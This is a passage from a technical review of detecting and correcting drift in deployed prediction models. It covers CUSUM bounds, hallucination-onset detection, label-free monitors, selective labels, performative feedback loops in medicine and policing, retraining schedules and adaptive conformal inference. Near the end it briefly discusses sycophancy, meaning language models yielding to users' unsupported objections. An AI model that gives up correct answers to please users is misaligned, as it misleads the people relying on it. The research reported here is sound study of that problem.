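The basic CUSUM rule needs both default rates, but a lender cannot know in advance how bad the next recession will be. Ram and Ramdas prove a version of the bound that needs only a range of conditions that count as normal. It replaces KL with the divergence between the new conditions and the nearest normal ones. They also construct a detector that reaches the bound for large G when the observations stay within fixed limits and the change raises their average above a set level. This detector can be used on a record of defaults, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment.

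If the lender regards any rate up to 5% as normal, the formula still gives 446 loans for a jump to 10%, even though the detector is not given the new rate. Being vague about the old rate delays detection much more. If the lender regards any rate up to 7% as normal, the divergence falls to about 0.006 nats and the formula gives about 1,500 loans.

The average time between false alarms can be a misleading standard when conditions are this uncertain. A rule that gave a false alarm immediately 99 times in 100, and otherwise waited a million observations, would still average about 10,000 observations before a false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, therefore also requires the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations to be at most n/G, for every n. Ramdas proves that a detector can then achieve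 a delay of order ln(G) if and only if there is a list of fixed-size tests such that, for each possible new condition, at least one test gives a positive result more often than it would under any old condition.

### A measured example: hallucination in language models

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compares working detectors with Lorden's bound. The change is the point at which a language model starts to hallucinate, or make things up, and the observations are the tokens (words and word fragments) it produces one at a time. Human annotators had marked hallucinations in 943 of the 2,700 generated texts in the test set. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probabilities the language model had assigned. The divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens was about 3.5 nats, about 170 times the lender's figure per loan. With one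 false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the bound is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

The fastest detector caught only 24% of hallucinations and took 11.5 tokens on average to catch those. A simple linear detector caught 31% and took 30.8 tokens. When Itkin counted every miss as the longest delay possible in that text, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. These delays came under a generous false-alarm limit, which allowed roughly one false alarm per text of about 120 tokens. The average hallucinated passage lasted about 11 tokens, so a reader would often have seen all of it before the alarm.

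Most of the gap comes from information that the detector did not use. It condensed the 33 measurements into a single score, which carried only 0.78 nats per token. At that rate, the formula gives 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the formula, which assumes independent scores and long stretches of data, but consecutive scores were strongly correlated and detection happened quickly. Rescaling the score made no difference. Adding measurements that contained new information did not help either, because the trained score did not capture it.

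The bound of 1.3 tokens is an estimate, and another method of measuring the divergence gave 1.6, but both are far below 11.5. A hospital that condenses dozens of vital signs and test results into one score could lose a great deal of information. A lender would lose much less, because its record of defaults is already a single yes-or-no series.

### Monitoring without outcomes

A monitor that relies on outcomes can't detect a change until those outcomes arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a system that handles 300 cases a day, with an alarm that sounds when the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) drops by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, but it did not sound during the 33-day simulation when outcomes arrived a month late.

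A model's inputs and outputs, by contrast, are available at once. A lender can compare this month's applicants with those in the training data, and a hospital can track what its model reports. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of chest X-ray software, applies CUSUM to the rate at which the software reports each finding, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. A sudden rise may mean that the software has started to report disease that is not there, or that more patients are ill.

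Input monitoring cannot detect pure concept drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of the inputs doesn't change, neither does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them. For the hypothetical lender, an input monitor could therefore raise an alarm only by chance.

Input monitors also react to harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) tested 16 monitoring methods on 14 datasets whose inputs had changed. The change clearly reduced the model's accuracy in seven datasets but not in the other seven. One input test, D-MMD, flagged at least 68% of the batches in each harmful dataset. But it also flagged every batch in five of the seven harmless ones, including one where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 percentage points. When only the inputs change, accuracy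 falls if the new mix contains more of the cases that the model gets wrong. A monitor without outcome data cannot identify those cases, so it also reacts to other changes in the mix.

### Disagreement between models

Comparing predictions from several plausible models can make the alarm track actual harm more closely. Models that fit the same training data tend to agree where the data clearly determine the answer, but they can differ where the data leave it open, and their predictions there are more likely to be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses this idea in three stages.

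- **Train:** The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case. The average of that range serves as the main model's prediction.
- **Calibrate:** The monitor takes many batches of held-out cases from the original conditions. For each batch, it draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. These records show how much disagreement is normal.
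- **Deploy:** The monitor calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases and sounds the alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the calibration records. It needs neither outcomes nor the original training data.

D3M's detection rate varied with the data. On images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, it detected the harmful change in 89% of trials with batches of 10 cases and 99% with batches of 50. On everyday photographs that differed subtly from the training set, the rates were 40% and 74%. Two tests that compare inputs, MMD-D and H-divergence, detected the change in the photographs in 5% and 4% of trials with batches of 50, no better than chance. On heart-disease records, D3M averaged 69% with batches of 50, but its results varied widely between runs. Another test of this kind detected the change in 98% of trials.

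Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it on later half-years. The patients changed, but accuracy hardly fell, so there was little reason to raise an alarm, and D3M gave fewer false alarms than the other methods. The researchers also trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Accuracy clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change.

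These detection rates come with many more false alarms than the lender would accept. If the alarm is set to sound on 10% of unchanged batches, consecutive batches of 50 would produce one false alarm per 500 cases. D3M also misses the same kind of change that input monitoring does, because it calculates disagreement from the inputs alone.

### Testing for a fall in performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests with known error rates, and that they should test for changes in the data separately from losses in performance. The main performance test signals a problem only if accuracy has fallen by more than a margin clinicians consider acceptable. Another checks whether accuracy still meets a fixed minimum. They also propose testing whether the model's mistakes have shifted toward particular kinds of patients, since a stable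 average can hide a decline in one group.

Dolin and colleagues prefer statistical tests with known error rates to a model that updates itself continually, because such a model needs frequent true outcomes and is hard to audit. The case for known error rates is strong, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as a test is repeated. A hospital that ran a test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate would get a false alarm about every 20 weeks, even if nothing changed. CUSUM suits continuous monitoring better because its threshold can be set to account for repeated checking. Dolin and colleagues also concede that most existing tests work best for abrupt changes and may miss slow ones.

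The larger obstacle is that performance tests need true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer of them. An auxiliary model estimates the outcomes of many recent cases, and a small set of true outcomes is used to correct for errors in those estimates. The method raises an alarm when the deployed model's estimated error exceeds its normal level by more than a tolerated amount, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm. It can work with few true outcomes, but some must come from after the change.

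## Outcomes that arrive late, partly, or altered by the decision

Some of the outcomes that monitoring and retraining depend on arrive months late, and some never arrive because the decision ruled them out. Others arrive on time but partly reflect what people did in response to the model's prediction.

### Late outcomes

At 100 loans a week, the hypothetical lender makes about 5,200 more loans in the 12 months before it sees the first full outcome from the changed period. About 520 of those borrowers will default, compared with about 260 at the old rate. The lender then needs several more weeks of results (446 loans, by the CUSUM formula) before it can be confident that the rate has changed.

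Clinical delays are usually shorter. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes in acute care typically arrived within hours or days, while diagnostic and imaging outcomes took weeks. But the busiest system made 1.24 million predictions, or at least 1,700 a day, so even a short delay leaves thousands of them unchecked.

A lender can shorten the wait by tracking an early substitute for default, such as a missed first payment. Suppose 3% of borrowers missed their first payment before the downturn and 6% do so after it. The detection formula then requires about 760 loans, more than for defaults, because missed first payments are rarer. But each result arrives after only a month, so the alarm would sound about 12 weeks after the change instead of about 56.

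This works only while the substitute keeps predicting the outcome. Suppose that, before the downturn, 3% of borrowers missed the first payment. Of these, 60% went on to default, against 3.3% of the others, which gives the old default rate of 5%. If the downturn then costs people their jobs several months after they borrow, the share who miss the first payment might stay at 3% while the default rate among the others rises to 8.5%. The overall default rate would double to 10% with no change in the substitute. A payment holiday could be even more misleading, because missed payments would fall just as borrowers got into trouble. The lender can check whether the substitute still works only by comparing it with full outcomes, which take a year.

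Some substitutes are unreliable from the start. Zanger-Tishler et al. (2024) point out that in many fields the gap between true and substitute outcomes is not random, and give criminal offending as an example. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so a change in patrols can look like a change in crime.

### Applicants the lender refused

A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it occurs whenever one of the possible decisions prevents the outcome from being observed. For instance, an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired.

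The problem makes some errors much harder to correct than others. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated default rate is above 10%. If the model estimates a group's rate at 6% when the true rate is 12%, the lender makes the loans and discovers the mistake within about a year. But if the model estimates 12% when the true rate has fallen to 6%, nobody in the group gets a loan, so the lender gets no new data about them. Retraining can only reuse old records or extrapolate from other borrowers, and may well produce 12% again. A lender that tightens its rules in a recession may therefore be slow to notice the recovery.

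The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. It works only if approval, among applicants with the same recorded details, did not depend on anything else that predicts repayment, and if every type of applicant had some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under conditions of this kind. When the decision-maker may have used information missing from the records, the paper obtains only a range of possible values, and only for certain measures of error.

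De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections can fail even when the records are complete. For example, if the lender applied a strict cut-off and refused everyone above 10%, there are no approved applicants of that type to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with expert judgement where experts consistently make the same decision about similar cases. That is reasonable in a stable field, but after a sudden change the experts may agree on a decision that is out of date.

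The most direct remedy is to approve at random a few applicants whom the model would refuse. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates selective labels to bandit problems because this is a form of exploration. Suppose the lender would refuse 50 people a week from one group but approves five of them by lottery. After 40 weeks it has made 200 such loans, and if 10% default, the standard error of its estimate is about two percentage points, small enough to tell a 6% default rate from 12%. Because a lottery chose the borrowers, unrecorded information can't bias the result. But the last outcome arrives about 21 months after the experiment began. The method also suits only decisions where a wrong approval is tolerable, so a bank can use it more easily than a court deciding which defendants to release.

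Differences between human decision-makers can provide some of the same information without an experiment. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces a method called contraction, which compares a model with judges who make bail decisions. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and that out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 60. The researchers know what all 90 did after release. They remove the 30 the model ranks as riskiest, leaving 60. If six of these missed their court date, compared with nine of the strict judge's 60, the model chose better at the same release rate.

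Contraction doesn't require a guess about what any jailed defendant would have done, and it works even if the judges relied on impressions that nobody wrote down. However, it can't assess a policy that releases a larger share of defendants than the most lenient judge does. If that judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, nobody knows what the other ten would have done. Researchers can get past this limit by plotting misconduct against release rates across many judges and extending the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, but this assumes that the trend continues.

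*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same differences to train models as well as evaluate them, but finds that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes more efficient methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

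All the methods that compare decision-makers depend on them deciding similar cases differently. If a lender replaces 50 loan officers with one model, similar applicants all get the same answer, and the lender loses the differences it could have used to detect wrongful refusals.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives a formal account of them.

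Ordinary training looks for the parameters, θ, with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model is in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

There are two ways for a model to be the best:

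- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models the developer could deploy.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.

Suppose the lender predicts a single default rate, p, for a group and sets the interest rate accordingly. The true default rate is 8% + 0.2p, because borrowers default more often when interest rates are higher. If the lender starts with a prediction of 5%, then 9% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 9%, and 9.8% default. It then predicts 9.8%, and 9.96% default. The predictions approach 10%, which is stable because 8% + 0.2 × 10% = 10%. Each round of retraining reduces the remaining gap to a fifth of its previous size.

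If the effect of the prediction were 1.2 instead of 0.2, the predictions would go from 5% to 14%, then 25%, then 38%, and retraining would drive up the default rate that it was supposed to estimate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the gap by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

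Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any of these assumptions fails. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts could alternate similarly if every driver avoided the road with the predicted jam.

### Why a stable model may still be a bad one

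The lender's stable prediction of 10% is correct, but it does not have the lowest performative risk. Its average squared error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the lender predicted 0% and charged interest to match, only 8% of borrowers would default and the average squared error would be 0.08. The model with the lowest performative risk therefore always underestimates defaults. Using it would lose the lender money, because the interest would include nothing to cover the 8% who default. Minimizing prediction error, even after allowing for the effect of the prediction, is a different goal from making a good decision.

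Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have only a weak effect on the data and the loss is strongly curved. When the effect is stronger, the stable model can be the worst one available. Suppose the default rate were 20% + 0.6p, where p is the predicted rate. Retraining would settle at a prediction of 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting either 0% or 100% would give 0.20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk for every ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

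Later work has mostly made stability easier to reach. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that converge faster by combining results from several earlier rounds, and others that protect underrepresented groups as they converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds will converge to stability, though the stable result must be a mixture of models when no single model is stable. These results are useful to a developer who wants to stop retraining, but they don't establish that the stable model or mixture is a good one.

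The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. A lender that waits a year for outcomes can complete only one round of retraining a year. If ε were 0.8, the lender would need about three years to halve the gap, and the economy would probably have changed by then. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore treats detecting drift that the model has caused as a separate task.

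### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the same problem in 1976. He argued that statistical relationships observed under one government policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour once they expect the new policy. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In earlier decades, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to roughly where it was.

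Lucas proposed modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. Perdomo and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly people respond to a prediction, and need no theory of why they respond. Their framework is therefore easier to apply, but a lender can't use it to forecast how people would respond to a policy the lender has never tried. Lucas's approach allows such forecasts if its theory of behaviour is right, but economists often disagree about whether it is.

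### When retraining makes a model worse

Retraining usually helps when predictions don't affect the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 on emergency patients from the next six years. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who was not admitted, averaged 0.875. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893. But this was a simulation, so no doctor had acted on the predictions.

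If doctors act on a model's warnings, successful treatment can make the next model less accurate. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors treat the patient, who survives. The record shows that a patient with signs of danger survived. A model trained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a study in which Vaid and colleagues simulated this effect with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model classifies correctly.

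- When hospitals used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- When hospitals first used a model for acute kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict death, the new model lost 8% to 15%.
- When hospitals introduced both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The second result is the most worrying for hospitals, because someone else's model could damage a new one even if the new model's developer did everything right. The losses could be smaller or larger in a real hospital, depending on how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. Scotland has faced this problem with a score its health service gives family doctors for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that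 when the developers were preparing the fourth version of the score, doctors could already see the third and might act on it.

A model can also harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would help most.

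In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without it, 60% and 20% do. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Because the survival gap between the groups is now wider, the model's accuracy, measured by AUC, rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

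A rise in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on who got the treatment before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked this out for a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
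|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the last row, a hospital uses the model in a common way, to start treating people at high risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them have the bad outcome, the two groups become more alike, and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might respond to the fall by switching off a model that was saving lives. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, can mislead too. In the same setting, if a model's probabilities were right before deployment and are still right afterwards, the changes it made to treatment had no effect on outcomes.

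Retraining can then make a harmful policy permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Even if the machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will contain no evidence of it, because none of these patients will be given ECMO.

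A prediction can block learning without changing any outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient who is predicted to die and who would have died even with treatment. The prediction was right, but nobody can confirm it, because a patient whom treatment could have saved would also have died without it.

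Policing combines this kind of feedback with selective labels, since officers discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends one officer each day to one of two areas. The chance of choosing an area equals its share of all the incidents recorded so far. If visits find a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, B's share of new records is always a little higher than its share of visits, so its share of visits keeps rising. The paper proves that in the long run every patrol goes to B, even though B should get only slightly more than half the visits. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and early luck, so the system never learns that the areas are the same.

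They repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. One of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their remedy is to discard more records from the areas that police visit most. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system drops 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions, including when Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol, a commercial policing program, without altering the program. But the remedy depends on recorded incidents following true crime rates, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. The system would also take longer to detect a real change in crime, because with a 90–10 split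 and equal crime rates, it keeps only 18% of the incidents.

### Breaking the loop

Most remedies researchers have suggested for clinical models depend on a record of how and when predictions influenced doctors' decisions. Vaid and colleagues recommend keeping such a record and simulating each model's updates at each hospital before using the model. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says the findings also apply to predictive models outside medicine.

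With such records, developers can build a prediction-under-intervention model, which estimates how likely a patient is to survive with the treatment and without it. An ordinary model estimates survival given whatever treatment similar patients used to get. In the radiotherapy example, the new model would show a gain of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the patients who benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer this approach to ordinary models where it is feasible, but it needs either data from randomised trials or records that include every important reason for a treatment decision, and doctors, like judges, often act on things they don't write down.

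The strongest test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns hospitals or clinicians to work with or without the model. Researchers then compare patient outcomes rather than predictive accuracy. The group without the model also provides outcomes that the model's predictions have not altered. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, only a handful of deployed models have been through such a trial.

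Trials are slow as well as rare. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date. In 2016, for example, new international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A trial running at the time would have had to change both its outcome and its standard of care partway through.

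## How models are corrected after deployment

Once an organisation has usable evidence that its model is out of date, it still has to change the model. Its response lag is the number of decisions it makes between a change in conditions and the first corrected decision. The hypothetical lender makes about 5,650 loans between the change and its alarm. Four weeks of retraining and testing would add about 400 more, for a response lag of about 6,050 loans, so even instant retraining would remove only a small part of the lag.

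The main methods of correction differ in what they need, how fast they act and what they can't repair.

| Method | What it needs | How fast it acts | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Outcomes from the new conditions, and time to train and test | On the next scheduled date | A change too recent to fill much of the training data |
| Updating after every outcome | Prompt and reliable outcomes | As soon as outcomes arrive | A change whose outcomes are still to come |
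| Shifting weight between models | Outcomes, and a model that suits the new conditions | After enough outcomes to tell the models apart | Conditions that none of the models fits |
| Adjusting to unlabelled inputs | New inputs only | Almost immediately | Concept drift |
| Giving a general model new information to read | An accurate, current description of the change | As soon as the description exists | A change that nobody has described |

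### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest correction is to retrain on recent data at fixed intervals. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the best schedule as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of an ageing model's mistakes. One retraining may not be enough, because most of the training data may still come from the old conditions. Suppose the lender retrains one month after the first changed outcomes arrive, using the last 12 months of completed loans. Only a twelfth of the data reflects the new default rate of 10%, so the new model estimates 5.4%.

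Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared a fixed retraining schedule with two alarms. One triggered retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other, ADWIN, triggered it when the error rates in two parts of a recent window differed by more than chance could explain. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. If the model's parameters stayed fixed between retrainings, the schedule beat both alarms after sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. The alarms beat the schedule only when conditions switched back and forth.

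The threshold alarm used most of its retrainings before the change, in response to chance errors, and ADWIN tended to miss gradual changes. On a set of card transactions of which only 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN used up every retraining on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. The schedule had an advantage because every stream contained a change halfway through, so about half of its retrainings were sure to come afterwards. But if training and deployment take longer than the interval between scheduled retrainings, the next one can't start on time, and about half of them never happen.

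### Updating after every outcome

In the same experiments, Dasari also let the model adjust its parameters slightly after every outcome. With these updates, no retraining policy differed from never retraining by a practically significant margin in any of 54 comparisons. This result strongly favors updating continually, but it comes from a simple linear model that received each outcome immediately. One of the datasets contained real loans, whose outcomes take months or years to arrive in practice.

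A forecaster can also leave the model unchanged and update only its margin of error. Conformal prediction uses past errors to turn a single forecast into a range. If a hospital forecasts 200 emergency patients, and 90% of its past errors were 30 patients or fewer, the range is 170 to 230. This range has a 90% chance of containing the true number if conditions are the same as when the past errors were recorded. If conditions have changed, the true number may fall outside the range far more often.

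Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solve this with one adjustable number, the working error level, a. The range is just wide enough to cover all but a share a of the past errors. After each case, the method updates a:

new a = a + g · (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and g sets the step size. With a target of 0.1 and g = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the next range, while a hit raises a by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so a stays level only when one range in ten misses.

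The method comes with a guarantee for any number of cases, T, where a₁ is the starting level:

|average miss rate − target| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (g·T)

Starting from a₁ = 0.1 with g = 0.01, the average miss rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and about 0.9 points after 10,000, however conditions change. If a falls below 0, the range becomes unlimited and can't miss, so a rises again. If a rises above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so a falls. So a stays between −g and 1 + g, never more than 0.91 from where it started. Its net change after T cases equals g·T times the gap between the target and the average miss rate, so that gap has to shrink as T grows.

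The guarantee doesn't ensure that the ranges are useful, since an unlimited range is always right. It also applies only to the average over the whole stream of data, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual guarantee. Suppose the hospital makes eight forecasts a day and compares them with a fixed set of past errors. During 50 calm days every range is right, so a rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the ranges cover only the smaller half of the past errors. If conditions then change sharply, all 56 forecasts in the next week can miss before a falls below zero. The average miss rate over the 57 days would then be 12%, close to the target of 10%, even though every range was wrong in the week when the hospital most needed them.

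Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move each day. On four stocks where a fixed error level had clearly failed, the adaptive version stayed close to its target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But they measured this with a moving average over 500 trading days, or about two years, which could also hide a bad week. A larger g would shorten such failures but would also make the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow.

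Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the step size as conditions change and limits regret over every stretch of a chosen length, not only the whole stream. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation partly to old predictions, which no longer match current conditions, and revises them as new data arrive.

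Late outcomes weaken the guarantee much more. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of d cases, the method behaves like d separate copies, each learning from every dth case, so the bound is d times larger. With a delay of 10 cases, the bound after 10,000 cases is 9 percentage points instead of 0.9. If the lender used the method to forecast how much each borrower would repay, the delay would be a year's lending, or about 5,200 loans. The lender would have to make 52 million loans, over 10,000 years, to bring the bound down to 0.9 points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) sets a maximum delay and discards any outcome that arrives later, but its bound also grows with that maximum.

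These figures are worst cases. In practice, the effect depends on how long old errors stay informative. In one set of El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, each forecast error tended to resemble the one before, and feedback improved the ranges only while the delay was shorter than the time over which errors stayed related. After sudden shifts, longer delays made the temporary failures more severe, though not consistently longer.

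### Shifting weight between models

An organisation with several models can change how much it relies on each. The lender might keep one model for normal times, which predicts a default rate of 5%, and one for recessions, which predicts 10%. It then uses a weighted average of the two predictions. After each loan is repaid or defaults, the lender multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A default doubles the ratio of the recession model's weight to the other's, and a repayment reduces that ratio by about 5%.

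These changes are the CUSUM scores in another form. If the recession model starts with 1% of the weight, it reaches half after about 220 completed loans at the new rate. This is faster than the alarm, because the average begins to move before anyone could be confident of a change. But a long calm period can make the method very slow. If the models start with equal weights, 1,000 loans at the old rate leave the recession model with so little weight that it takes about 800 loans at the new rate to recover. A minimum weight of 1% prevents this, but makes predictions slightly less accurate in normal times.

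The method can only shift weight among the models it has. If the true default rate rose to 20%, nearly all the weight would go to the recession model, and the lender would still expect only half the defaults that occurred.

### Adjusting to unlabelled inputs

Covariate shift can be easier to correct, because the new inputs are available before any outcomes. A common method weights each old record by the current share of similar cases divided by their share in the old data. If patients over 70 used to make up 20% of a hospital's cases and now make up 40%, each old record of a patient over 70 counts twice and each old record of a younger patient counts 0.75 times.

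Weighting assumes that the link from inputs to outcome has not changed, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) makes explicit. Gibbs and Candès add that the weights must be known or estimated very accurately. Accurate estimates are easy to get for two age groups but hard to get for hundreds of measurements. Under pure concept drift, as in the hypothetical lender's case, every weight is 1, so the model stays the same.

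Test-time adaptation updates the model itself while it is in use. An image classifier, for example, can adjust its internal settings to darker pictures without anyone labelling them. Some versions train the model on its own confident predictions, which can reinforce any mistakes among them.

### Giving a language model new information to read

The methods above learn about a change from data, but people often announce changes in writing. When the definition of sepsis changed in 2016, a conventional prediction model could not use the new definition until its developers had relabelled the records and retrained it. A language model can read an announced change like this one and apply it the same day, without waiting for outcomes.

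A language model can also read a record of recent results and adjust its next decision. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models repeated choices whose losses changed over time. In most of the problems, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. Those models are now several generations old.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested much newer models on facts that change quickly. Web search raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 49% to 70%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34% to 65%. Many of the questions came from a set whose writers had revised them until leading models failed, so everyday accuracy is probably higher. Both companies have since released stronger models.

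When the models still answered wrongly, they had often found the right page but were misled by conflicting ones. Some of these pages were out of date. Others were newer than the right page but answered a slightly different question, such as who holds a record in the United States when the question was about the world. Choosing the newest page is therefore not a safe rule, although it would be enough to pass some earlier tests. Some reference answers were also wrong, and in 76% of those cases the facts had changed since the answer was written.

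A model should give up a wrong answer when it sees good evidence, but keep a right one when a user merely objects. Developers can't achieve this behavior simply by making models more stubborn or more agreeable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it worse at accepting real evidence.

Reading also reveals a change only if someone has noticed it and written about it. The lender might see news of layoffs and expect defaults to rise, but it won't find the current default rate of its own borrowers on any web page.

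### Writing new knowledge into the model

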